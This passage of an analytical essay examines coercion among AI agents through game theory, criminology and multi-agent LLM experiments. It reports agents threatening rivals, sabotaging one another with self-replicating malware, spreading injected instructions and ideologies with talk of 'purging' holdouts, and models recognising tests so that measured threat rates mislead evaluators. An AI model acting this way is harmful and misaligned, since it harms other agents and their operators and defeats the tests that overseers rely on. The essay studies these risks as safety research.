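This kind of extortion is closer to hard bargaining than to coercion, because an extortioner that withholds help leaves its partner no worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Still, it shows how a player can profit from pressure without winning a fight.

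Extortioners do badly against one another. Neither helps unless the other has just helped, and not always then, so both soon stop helping and gain nothing. In a population of extortioners and players that always help, the extortioners in this example settle at 20%, for much the same reason as the hawks. Even that share may not last, because other strategies can spread in this population, including tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move.

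Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations that could use any strategy based on the previous round. Extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten, because in a group that small, keeping a partner's payoff low noticeably weakens the competition. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart, 2013) likewise reports that generous strategies, which forgive some refusals, dominate in all but the smallest populations. Even millions of AI agents could compete in groups this small if they were spread across many markets. The vending-machine agents had only a few rivals at one location.

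Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. The side that adapts more slowly has the advantage. In a simulation of animals and the microbes living inside them, the slowly evolving animals took more than 90% of the gains because the microbes adjusted to their demands. A large seller whose agents never changed their terms might likewise take most of the gains from trade with buyers whose agents adapted every day, though nobody has tested this.

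People resist extortion more than a player that only maximises its gains would. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players did. People gave up some of their own money to punish the extortioners. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite for long games in which people knew that they faced a computer. More than half of the extortioners in those games earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may see less point in punishing a program that won't change its strategy, and if so, they may also resist a stubborn AI agent less.

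### Reputations for carrying out threats and for refusing

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat makes an aggressor's next threat more believable, while backing down makes it less believable. In the essay's example, carrying out a threat costs Alice $500, and each victim that gives in pays her $1,000. If she always follows through, she profits on average if more than a third of her victims pay. One extra payment covers the cost of carrying out two threats, so carrying them out can be profitable if it makes later victims more likely to pay.

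Reputation could concentrate aggression, because an established aggressor would get more from each threat than a newcomer. Copies of a model might share a reputation if victims assumed that all the copies would behave alike. But a record of threats drives away trading partners, and according to the essay, reputation would probably hurt most aggressors on balance.

An aggressor gains nothing by attacking an agent known to refuse to yield. We can model this by adding a third type to the hawk-dove game, a refuser that never attacks first but always fights back. With the same prize and cost as before, a hawk gains 2 from a dove but loses 4 on average against a refuser, so hawks die out once more than a sixth of the population are refusers.

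But refusers do badly while hawks are common. When 20% of the population are hawks and the rest are doves, a lone refuser earns nothing on average, while the others earn 0.8. If agents copied more successful agents, refusers would disappear before there were enough of them to deter anyone, so somebody would have to keep them in the population deliberately.

The outcome also depends on who commits first. If each side can predict the other perfectly, an aggressor has no reason to threaten a victim that is certain to refuse, but a victim has a reason to give in to an aggressor that is certain to follow through. The essay gives no general answer to which side would prevail.

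### Could training produce spite?

Hawks and extortioners hurt others to gain something. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry about AI systems that want to hurt others as an end in itself. They define spite as an intrinsic preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least in some conditions. This includes vengefulness, but not punishment used only as a deterrent. A spiteful agent would lose less from conflict, because it would value the damage to its opponent, so it would be more willing to carry out threats.

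Training could favour spite in several ways, most directly by rewarding agents for outdoing one another. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000. If her training rewarded her lead over Bob, carrying out the threat would improve her score by $9,500, even if he had nothing to concede. Spite could also help an agent indirectly, because others would believe its threats and give in more often. An agent could learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain. Or agents that train together could adopt a punishment so harsh that nobody ever provokes it, so training would never correct its severity.

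An experiment with people supports part of the first argument. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In some games, a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players cooperated 55% of the time without a bonus and 35% with one. Excluding the bonus, extortioners in the bonus games earned less than generous players did in the games without one. They came out ahead only because of the bonus, and they kept extorting even when their partners retaliated. The students may have been motivated by money rather than spite, but rewarding relative success made extortion worthwhile. The vending-machine agents were similarly told that only the most profitable would stay in operation.

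Macé and colleagues propose that developers reward absolute instead of relative performance and give agents some credit for benefiting others. Developers could also replace win-or-lose games with tasks that teach the same skills, remove vengeful examples from training data, and search for situations that provoke spite so they can penalise it. Spite is hard to tell from justified punishment, but developers would need to distinguish them because an agent that never punishes anyone would be easy to exploit.

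The main objection to reducing spite in AI agents is that rivals might offer worse terms to an agent that seems less spiteful. Macé and colleagues think that reducing spite is still moderately more likely to help than to harm, because rivals may be unable to see that an agent has changed or may have already settled on their demands. But if rivals can't see an agent's spite, it can't frighten them into concessions, which weakens one of Macé and colleagues' reasons for expecting agents to be spiteful. These claims rest on argument, and nobody has measured how much spite ordinary training produces.

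### Simulations with language models

Researchers have started to run evolutionary simulations with language models. These measure whether agents cooperate and don't include explicit threats, so they are only indirect evidence about coercion.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players with these strategies then competed, and copies of successful players replaced others until all had the same attitude. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using 12 players and 500 runs for each condition. The table shows how often the aggressive players took over when the models received the standard prompt. In the columns "with errors", each move had a 10% chance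 of being reversed.

| Share of runs that ended all-aggressive | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

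Aggressive strategies usually lost, even when they began in the majority. Errors removed much of the cooperative players' advantage, probably because a strategy that retaliates can't distinguish an accident from an attack. Aggressive players also did better with improved strategies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the share of runs in which aggressive players took over rose from 2% to 23% from an even start, and from 12% to 59% when they began in the majority.

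But every run continues until only one attitude is left, so the design can't show whether a few aggressors would survive indefinitely among peaceful agents, as they can in the hawk-dove game.

Selfish agents did much better in a larger simulation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modelled 512 users who each chose an AI model and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. Users tended to copy others who earned more. When agents played in groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish agents, depending on the game. In groups of four, the range was 44% to 82%. The agents could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones, so they couldn't punish anyone in particular.

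The games' rules may explain much of the difference between these results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games under different rules, then simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. In the next table, 0% is what everyone would earn if nobody cooperated and 100% is what they would earn if everybody did.

| Rules | Average earnings before switching | After switching |
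|---|---|---|
| A single game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A trusted mediator can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

Competition drove out cooperation where defecting was more rewarding, but made it nearly universal where cooperating was more rewarding. In the single games, the other models outcompeted GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated.

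Reputation worked poorly when agents changed partners every round but could see each partner's record. They earned only 32% of the possible gain, and more detailed records lowered that to 23%. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with strangers who had no record, although in theory these records can sustain full cooperation. If the models handle threats the same way, publishing aggressors' records may do less good than theory suggests.

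### Do developers or markets decide which agents spread?

Evolutionary models apply only if success makes a type of agent more common. Animals inherit their behaviour, but a developer can change a model's behaviour in the next round of training, as Anthropic did after its vending-machine tests. If developers reliably remove aggression, it won't spread even if it is profitable.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that the results varied more with the company than with the model's generation, which is some evidence that the developer matters. With the standard prompt, an even start and no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed almost exactly like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when aggressive players began in the majority, they took over in 12% of runs with the newer model and 36% with the older one. Google's two models also differed considerably. Each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so some of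 the differences may reflect programming skill.

Market success can still make aggressive agents more common through operators' choices. An operator that sees a rival profit from aggression can switch to another company's model or rewrite its agents' instructions. The simulation by Willis and colleagues assumes this kind of copying and leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would slow it down. Nobody has measured how often real operators copy more aggressive rivals.

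Most likely, some developers will restrain their models while other agents do whatever earns the most. In a hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and a penalty of 10 for losing a fight, if careful developers supply half of all agents and make them permanent doves, hawks still settle at 20% of the whole population, which is now 40% of the remaining agents. The careful developers have concentrated aggression among everyone else's agents without reducing the total. The total falls only when they supply more than 80% of agents, and by then every other agent is a hawk.

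Developers would do far better to supply refusers, because the hawks would be driven out once refusers made up a little over a sixth of the population. But until the hawks were gone, operators of refusers would earn less than operators of doves, so they would have a reason to switch to another developer.

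## Are aggressors and victims often the same agents?

In the hawk-dove game, hawks attack everyone they meet, so they also fight one another and suffer all of the injuries. Similarly, people who commit crimes are more likely than others to be victims of crime, which criminologists call the victim-offender overlap. If AI agents showed the same pattern, protecting likely victims and restraining likely aggressors would often involve the same agents. Nobody has measured the overlap for coercion between AI agents, so the evidence for it comes from human data and from experiments in which agents fight or corrupt one another.

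### How strong is the overlap among people?

Marvin Wolfgang found in 1958 that most murder victims in Philadelphia had arrest records (Berg and Schreck, 2022, *The Meaning of the Victim–Offender Overlap for Criminological Theory and Crime*). At first, he and other criminologists thought this was peculiar to poor urban areas. Later surveys found the overlap between victims and offenders in general populations, prisons and even preschools. Of 37 studies published between 1958 and 2011, 31 found considerable support for it and six found mixed or limited support.

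In *Link Between Offending and Victimization Among Adolescents* (1991), Lauritsen, Sampson and Laub used five years of interviews with young Americans to model who suffered assault, robbery, theft or vandalism. In 15 of their 16 statistical models, a delinquent lifestyle had the largest direct effect on the risk of being a victim. It also accounted for a third to a half of the difference in risk between the sexes.

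Researchers usually measure the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if offending and victimisation are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Beckley, Caspi and colleagues (2017), in *The Developmental Nature of the Victim-Offender Overlap*, list earlier estimates from 0.24 to 0.50. Their own study of 2,232 twins from England and Wales found a correlation of 0.42, which is high for criminology.

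Police records also show an overlap. Erwin, Hennecke and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Relationships between Criminal Offending and Victimization*, checked six years of police data on a random tenth of New Zealand's adult residents, about 393,000 people. About 4,000 had records as both victims and offenders, compared with the roughly 1,200 that would be expected if offending and victimization were unrelated.

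| | Offenders who were also victims | Non-offenders who were victims | Victims who also offended | Non-victims who offended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand adults, police records | 21% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| British twins at 18, own accounts | 59% | 32% | 64% | 37% |

The twins' figures are higher because a single minor offence was enough to count. The New Zealand figures probably understate the overlap, because victims there report only about a quarter of crimes and offenders have reason to avoid the police. Even so, the overlap is far from complete, since 79% of the New Zealand offenders had no record as victims.

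The overlap is weaker for property crime. Erwin and colleagues' figures imply that about 27% of recorded victims of violence were also offenders, compared with 12% of property-crime victims. Thieves have reason to target wealthy people, who have less reason to commit crimes themselves. There is no overlap when the victim is physically unable to offend, as with small children.

Coercion for gain may be closer to theft than to a bar fight, because an aggressor that wants concessions will look for victims that have something to concede, whether or not those victims threaten anyone. In Sechser's data, China was a frequent target but not one of the ten states that made the most threats. The overlap between aggressors and victims among AI agents could therefore be smaller than the figures for human violence suggest, though this is an inference.

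### Shared traits and shared surroundings

In *Reappraising and Redirecting Research on the Victim–Offender Overlap*, Berg and Mulford (2020) examined 78 publications and concluded that the scientific meaning of the overlap between victims and offenders was still unclear. Four explanations fit the correlation, and they have different implications for prevention.

One explanation for the overlap is that the same traits lead people to offend and to become victims. An impulsive person may start fights and also leave the door unlocked. If so, teaching self-control would reduce both offending and victimisation, but protecting someone from crime wouldn't make them less likely to commit it. Berg and Schreck cite an estimate that programmes for boys aged 7 to 13, if they worked 30% of the time, would cut both homicide offending and victimisation by nearly a third.

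Measured traits explain only a little of the overlap. When Beckley and colleagues adjusted for low self-control in childhood, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.37. Adjusting for a combined score of childhood traits and hardships had about the same effect.

Another explanation is shared exposure. Someone who spends every weekend in a rough bar has more chances both to hit people and to get hit. If so, the remedy would be to change the setting, for example by improving security at the bar.

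The twins provide some evidence that the overlap comes more from people's surroundings and experiences than from their genes. If genes caused the overlap, one twin's victimisation should predict the other twin's offending much better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones. But the correlations were nearly the same, at about 0.25 for identical pairs and 0.23 for fraternal ones. Beckley and colleagues attribute 40% of the overlap to surroundings that twins share, 37% to experiences that only one twin had, and 22% to genes. The margins of error are wide, and the 40% could be anywhere from 10% to 68%. Other studies have adjusted for how people spend their time and still found a strong overlap, but they used crude measures, such as the number of nights out.

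If AI aggressors and victims share a trait, it might be a readiness to obey whoever writes to them. An obedient model would be easy to order to make threats and easy for an outsider to take over. The evidence for this is weak. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to convert others to ideologies such as the supremacy of AI over people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both resisted AI supremacy. In Smith and colleagues' coercion test, however, Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever made threats, while GPT-5.4 made them in most reviews. Resisting manipulation and refusing to threaten don't seem to be the same trait, although two models are too few to be sure.

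The evidence that surroundings matter is better, but it covers only aggression. In Zhang and colleagues' workplace test, agents misbehaved far more often when they had an opportunity. Nobody measured whether agents in the same situations were also more likely to become victims. That seems plausible in a market where threats are routine, such as the vending-machine simulation, because every agent there has rivals that it might threaten or be threatened by.

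### Retaliation

Some people are both victims and aggressors because they retaliate, but this accounts for little of the overlap in New Zealand's records. Of the people recorded as both victims and offenders, only 5.6% had committed an offence against someone who had also offended against them. The true figure is probably higher, because a victim who plans revenge may not call the police. The 5.6% also excludes people who take their anger out on somebody else.

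Many violent incidents grow out of arguments, and it is hard to predict at the start who will become the victim. Berg and Schreck describe a study that compared disputes involving prisoners in Pennsylvania with disputes involving people they knew outside. The prisoners provoked their opponents more and apologised less, and bystanders more often took sides. If retaliation causes the overlap between aggressors and victims, calming disputes early would protect both parties, but arming likely victims could make things worse.

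AI agents fought one another in Anthropic's software-rewriting experiment, and Anderson adds that some escalated to sabotaging others with self-replicating malware. Several agents in one dispute could therefore be both attackers and victims. This is direct evidence that the roles overlap in fighting, but it isn't direct evidence about coercion, because the agents made no demands.

It also isn't clear that they were retaliating. An agent trying to finish its own version might shut down a rival that had never attacked it. An experimenter could test this by running the same agent against one opponent that attacks and another that only gets in the way. If the agent was much more aggressive towards the attacker, retaliation would be the more likely explanation.

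### Does being a victim lead to offending?

Being a victim could also change how people later treat others. *Victims, offenders and victim-offender overlaps of knife crime* cites a study of Swiss youths who felt less shame or remorse about offending after they had been victims. If this effect is strong, helping victims soon after a crime would also protect the people they might otherwise harm.

Erwin and colleagues followed the same people from month to month, which removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as where someone grew up. Being a victim made people more likely to offend, and offending made them more likely to become victims, but only for a few months. The link weakened when the researchers excluded incidents in which someone was both victim and offender. They conclude that lasting differences between people explain most of the overlap between the two groups.

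Erwin and colleagues summarise three earlier studies, which found that offending raised the risk of becoming a victim but not the reverse. Offenders spend time with other offenders, and they make convenient targets because they can't easily go to the police. If the effect runs only that way, protecting people from crime won't make them offend less. But these studies relied on surveys of unrepresentative groups, and surveys often can't show whether the offending or the victimisation came first. Berg and Mulford point out that it is generally not feasible to establish the order even within a single incident.

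A study of Chicago suggests that victimisation can spread from person to person. Ben Green, Thibaut Horel and Andrew Papachristos (2017) examined 138,163 people whom the police had arrested between 2006 and 2014, nearly 10,000 of whom had gunshot injuries, according to PBS. They linked people arrested together, then used a model in which a shooting raises the estimated risk to the victim's close associates. Using this model, they attributed 63% of the shootings to contagion. Chicago magazine reports that victims were shot an average of 125 days after the associate most responsible for exposing them to the violence.

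Contagion is hard to tell apart from similarity. People who get arrested together often live in the same area and take similar risks, so several might get shot even if no shooting affected another. Timing helps separate the two, because a lasting similarity wouldn't by itself make one shooting follow soon after another. But a gang feud would, by putting a whole group in danger for the same few months. The 63% is therefore an estimate that depends on the model, rather than a count of shootings known to have caused others. It also describes only the victims and doesn't identify the shooters.

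*A Within-Individual Examination of the Predictors of Gun Carrying During Adolescence* comes closer to showing how victims or witnesses become dangerous to others, because it compares young men with themselves at different times. Gun carrying was most strongly associated with friends' carrying, exposure to gun violence and other offending. This design rules out fixed differences in character as an explanation, but a feud that affected a whole group of friends could still produce the same associations.

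### Hijacked agents

An AI agent can change from victim to aggressor within minutes. Agents read messages and documents from people and other agents, and an attacker can use these for prompt injection, which means putting instructions in them that redirect the agent's work. The instructions may also tell the agent to pass them on to other agents. Anderson traces research on such self-spreading instructions to Lee and Tiwari (2024). Schroeder de Witt argues in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that securing each agent separately won't be enough to deal with attacks that spread through a network.

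Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a slower kind of spread, in which agents persuade one another. They had six agents work on a software project and gave one of them an ideology to spread. That agent could only send messages. Another agent counted as infected if its notes to itself ended up clearly advocating the ideology.

Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one colleague and had to rely on it to reach the rest.

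In runs with harmful ideologies, agents commonly discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined. Some of these discussions were between converts, agents that had started out uninfected. One agent treated a colleague's silence as disobedience and called for its isolation. These runs are the closest any experiment has come to showing victims of manipulation becoming aggressors, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Such treatment would be coercion if the colleague knew that it had to join or lose its place in the team, but the published messages show converts planning among themselves, not threatening the colleague.

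In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation, keeping only their files. Some ideas survived ten meetings, but many changed. One that began as support for American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux. A threat might be harder to spread than an ideology, because its demand must stay intact to be useful to whoever started it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited, because a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost completely immune. Anderson agrees that this kind of spread is easy to prevent for now, but suggests that researchers may struggle to simulate the ideas that would catch on in practice. Anderson also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on a form of influence that would be much harder to filter, in which subtle associations let one agent shift another's behaviour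 without either noticing.

Experiments have shown that a compromised agent can corrupt others. No one has yet measured whether compromised agents would often threaten others, or how often agents get hijacked in ordinary use.

### What is it worth to protect one agent?

Suppose an attacker hijacks a purchasing agent and steals $1,000 from its operator. The attacker then uses the agent to threaten ten suppliers with false complaints, and three give in and lose $500 each. Protecting the agent would have prevented $2,500 of harm, but only $1,000 of that fell on its operator. If protection costs $1,500, the operator has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save the operator and suppliers a combined $1,000 after its cost.

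Preventing a hijacking does more good if hijacked agents hijack others. Let R be the average number of further agents that each hijacked agent takes over. If R is below 1, the expected number of hijacked agents, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If each hijacking does $2,500 of harm, preventing the first would save $5,000 when R is 0.5 and $25,000 when R is 0.9.

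R is the number of agents that each hijacked agent meets multiplied by the chance of takeover at each meeting. If R is above 1, the hijacking can keep spreading until it runs short of vulnerable agents. With a 10% chance of takeover, R exceeds 1 once each hijacked agent meets more than ten others. Fully protecting a random share s of agents lowers R to R(1 − s), so if R is 2, protecting more than half of them stops sustained spread. This assumes agents meet at random. If a few agents deal with far more partners than the rest, protecting those few would reduce the spread more than protecting the same number at random.

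### Aggressors that nobody can threaten

In the purchasing example, the same security measure protects a likely victim (hardening) and restrains an agent that would otherwise have threatened ten others (targeting). When aggressors and victims overlap, there is much less need to choose between the two approaches.

How much protecting victims would reduce aggression depends on how many aggressors are also victims, and why. Protecting everyone in the New Zealand sample who had a record as a victim would reach only 6% of the population but 21% of the offenders, though it would still miss most of them. If the same traits led people both to offend and to become victims, even the offenders it reached might go on offending. When an AI agent is aggressive because it was hijacked, however, protecting it from hijacking removes the cause of the aggression.

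Berg and Schreck argue that crime policy should do more to help potential victims take precautions, because offenders choose targets that look vulnerable. They acknowledge that the people most at risk are often the least inclined to take them. This problem should be smaller for AI agents, since an operator can add a warning or restrict access without waiting for the agent to become more careful.

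An aggressor that nobody can threaten would not fit this pattern. It might have no reputation to lose, no regular partners and no money that others could take, or it might be too powerful to attack. Retaliation wouldn't deter it, and protecting past victims wouldn't restrain it, because it would never have been a victim. Making other agents harder to coerce could still limit its gains, but restraining it directly would require identifying it by the threats it made.

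Even if most aggressors are also victims, a single agent that nobody can threaten could do much of the harm. Suppose 99 agents threaten one another and each does $1,000 of harm a year, while one that nobody can threaten does $99,000. Of the 100 aggressors, 99 are also victims, but the one that isn't does half of the harm.

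## How well does restraining the likeliest aggressors work?

Restraining the likeliest aggressors requires identifying them, preferably before they have done most of their harm. Studies of human offending are of limited help with this, because they ranked people by offences already committed. In one Philadelphia cohort, 6% of the boys committed half of the offences, but a police officer who met the boys at age ten couldn't have picked out that 6%.

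Nobody has measured how much coercion any restraint on AI agents prevents. The best guide available comes from criminologists and police forces, who have tried for more than forty years to identify the most active offenders in advance.

### Picking out the busiest robbers

Selective incapacitation means giving longer prison terms to the offenders who seem likely to commit the most crimes, and often shorter terms to the rest. *Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982) made the best-known case for it, using a survey of about 2,100 men in prisons and jails in California, Michigan and Texas. Half of those who committed robberies reported fewer than five a year, but a tenth reported more than 87.

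Greenwood and Abrahamse gave each convicted robber or burglar a point for each of seven facts about his past:

- an earlier conviction for the same crime
- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- more than half of the previous two years behind bars
- less than half of the previous two years in work
- heroin or barbiturate use in the previous two years
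- heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile

Californian robbers with four points or more reported an average of 31 robberies a year, and those with one point or none reported two. If those rates are right, imprisoning a robber from the first group for a year prevents about 14 times as many robberies as imprisoning one from the second. Greenwood and Abrahamse calculated that California could cut robberies by 15% while imprisoning 5% fewer robbers. Lengthening every robber's sentence equally would have required 25% more prisoners for the same result. In Texas, where prisoners reported far fewer crimes, even a selective policy would have needed 30% more imprisoned robbers to cut robberies by 10%.

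The calculation is for an offender who commits λ crimes a year when free and serves an average of T years in prison per crime, counting unpunished crimes as zero. He commits a fraction 1/(1 + λT) of the crimes he would commit if he were never imprisoned. With ten crimes a year and a T of 0.03, prison prevents 23% of his crimes. The formula assumes that nobody takes an imprisoned robber's place and that each robber's rate of offending stays the same. Greenwood and Abrahamse said that both assumptions needed testing.

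Greenwood and Abrahamse had also compared the points only with past crimes, so they had not tested whether the points could predict future ones. Greenwood and Turner (1987), in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, followed about 200 of the Californian men after their release. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0% for guessing to 100% for the best possible prediction. The points had scored 39% against the Californian prisoners' own accounts of their past crimes, but only 24% against arrests after release. A shortened version scored 20% on a separate sample of about 2,700 young men. In the group of 200, the men with high scores had 1.1 arrests a year and the others had 0.8, which is a weak basis for giving one man a far longer sentence than another.

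The arrest records may be misleading, though. By the men's own accounts, those with high scores had a 1% to 2% chance of arrest for each crime, and the others had a 3% to 4% chance. If both figures are right, a man who commits three times as many robberies and faces less than half the risk each time will have only slightly more arrests. Alternatively, the men with high scores may have exaggerated. Greenwood and Turner couldn't tell which was true and concluded that they had neither confirmed nor refuted the 1982 findings.

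Later work has been less favorable. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) report in *Predictions put into practice* that a 1999 re-examination found the points wrongly marked many men as high-risk but were reasonably good at picking out low-risk ones. Bushway adds in *Incapacitation* that surveys of prisoners cover the months just before prison, when they were probably committing crimes at their highest rate. Early estimates based on such surveys were that a year in prison prevented nearly 200 felonies, while the best modern estimates are between two and five serious crimes.

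### A law for habitual thieves

Selective incapacitation seems to have worked much better in the Netherlands, where a law adopted in 2001 let judges give prolific offenders prison terms about ten times as long as usual. Ten cities began applying the law in 2001 and another 21 only after 2004, so the later cities show roughly what would have happened without it. Vollaard (2013) used this difference in timing in *Preventing crime through selective incapacitation* and found that the longer sentences reduced theft by 25%. Violent crime didn't change, which makes sense because the offenders were mainly thieves.

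These offenders were not hard to identify. According to Bushway, they averaged 31 earlier convictions, nearly all for minor property offences, and judges used the law only after treatment had failed. Each year one of them spent in prison prevented more than 50 reported crimes. This is far more than the American estimates, but the figures are only loosely comparable because the Dutch crimes were less serious and the United States already imprisoned a much larger share of its people.

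The method also accounts for replacement better than a survey of prisoners can. Vollaard counted all the thefts in each city, whoever committed them, so the figures would already include thefts by anyone who replaced the imprisoned thieves. Still, the first ten cities may have joined early because theft was unusually high and would have fallen anyway, and the prospect of a long sentence may have deterred some thieves who never received one.

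The benefit of imprisoning more prolific offenders diminished quickly. It was a quarter smaller in cities that had already imprisoned about 20% of them than in cities that had imprisoned about 9%, presumably because the courts had started with the worst cases. Blokland and Nieuwbeerta (2007), in *Selectively Incapacitating Frequent Offenders*, simulated a range of selective sentencing policies and found that imprisonment typically cost more than the prevented crimes would have.

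The Dutch result is encouraging for restraining AI agents that make many small threats, but not for stopping one whose first threat is catastrophic.

### Warning people before punishing them

Besides prison, another way to restrain a small group is focused deterrence, which tries to change the group's behaviour by telling its members exactly what will happen if they carry on. In the version that grew out of Boston's Operation Ceasefire in the 1990s, police, social workers and local residents speak to members of violent gangs. They offer help with jobs, housing or addiction to anyone who wants it, and warn that if one member commits an act of violence, the authorities will pursue the whole group. The warning is meant to give members a reason to restrain one another.

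The newest review, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026), covers 50 controlled evaluations and finds that crime fell by 23% on average compared with similar groups or places without a focused deterrence programme. In the nine randomised trials, the fall was 16%. The 16% figure is the better guide, because random assignment prevents cities from choosing to run a programme where crime was about to fall anyway. Programmes against gang violence did best. Many places had trouble running a programme as designed or keeping it going.

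*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 studies, none of them randomised trials. No study found that crime had moved to surrounding areas to a significant extent, and a few suggested that those areas benefited too. It is less clear which part of the programmes reduces crime, since they combine threats of punishment with offers of help and pressure from neighbours.

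A similar programme for AI agents would probably have to address operators, who care about losing an account even if their agents don't care about being shut down. Some operators may need help more than punishment, because their agents are aggressive only as a result of careless instructions, as may have happened in the matplotlib case. It is uncertain whether operators would respond as gangs did.

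### Two attempts at prediction in Chicago

In 2013, the Chicago police tried to prevent gun violence by predicting who would be involved in it. They used a statistical model based on who had been arrested with whom to produce a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people at the highest estimated risk. Headquarters sent the list to local commanders and let them decide how to act on it.

Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the city's homicide rate showed no effect either. But the police arrested them for shootings more often, possibly because some officers treated the list as a set of suspects when they had a shooting to solve. The list wasn't meant for investigating past crimes.

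A later model predicted much better. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to estimate each person's risk of becoming a shooting victim, and checked the estimates against 18 months of data not used to build the model. Almost 17% of the 500 people at highest predicted risk became victims in that time, 106 times the rate for the whole city.

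Heller and colleagues chose to predict victims rather than shooters because police often make no arrest after a shooting. A model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to arrest, and nobody could check its predictions against a complete list of shooters. Hospitals and police do know about nearly everyone who gets shot. Developers of AI agents face the same choice in deciding what to predict. Complaints about an agent depend on who complains, so a log of the messages it sent is a better record.

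Even with this model, more than 80% of the 500 people were not shot, and the 500 included only about 2% of Chicago's 4,244 shooting victims over the period. Heller and colleagues calculate that a programme that halved these people's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person, but they haven't shown that such a programme exists. Predictions don't prevent harm without an effective response, as the 2013 list illustrates.

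### Why rare aggressors are hard to pick out

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are aggressive, and a test flags 90% of aggressive agents (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). The test would flag 90 aggressive agents and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged agents would be aggressive.

The result depends heavily on how common aggression is.

| Aggressive agents among 10,000 | Aggressive agents flagged | Harmless agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are aggressive |
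|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Targeting has the most potential when a few agents do nearly all the harm, but that is also when most of the agents it flags are harmless. It can still be worthwhile. In the middle row, restraining every flagged agent stops 90 aggressors but also restrains 495 harmless agents, so it prevents more harm than it causes if an aggressor would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as a mistaken restraint. Banning flagged agents from the market might not meet that condition even when requiring an extra check by a human would.

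A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. Applied to the 585 flagged agents, it would flag 81 aggressive and about 25 harmless ones, so 77% of the agents that failed both tests would be aggressive. However, 19 of the original 100 aggressors would now escape instead of ten. Tests also often make the same errors. A harmless agent with a blunt manner may fail both, and an aggressive one that behaves well under observation may pass any number of tests.

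### Testing a model before anyone uses it

Developers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times before releasing it, whereas a parole board must predict what a person will do from a single life history. If the 10,000 agents in the example are copies of ten models, developers need to judge only ten models and can test each one carefully, which would prevent many of the 495 mistakes. Testing models would still miss agents that are aggressive because of their operators' instructions or their own memories.

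AI models are also easier to correct than people, because retraining a model, as Anthropic did after its vending-machine tests, changes every copy that receives the update, whereas imprisonment restrains only one person until the sentence ends.

Even when a model behaves naturally during testing, repeated runs can't rule out rare threats. If a model makes no threats in 3,000 independent runs of a scenario, its true rate in that scenario is probably below 0.1%. A popular model might encounter a million such situations a year, so it could still make as many as 1,000 threats a year.

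A more serious limit is that models may recognise tests, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often seemed to do in the fictional laboratory that Lynch and colleagues used in 2026. Suppose a model makes threats at 10% of its real opportunities, but recognises 90% of tests and makes no threats in those. Its measured rate will be 1%. Running more tests will narrow the margin of error around that 1% without moving it closer to 10%. The robbers with high scores may have been a similar case, if they committed more crimes but were caught less often for each one.

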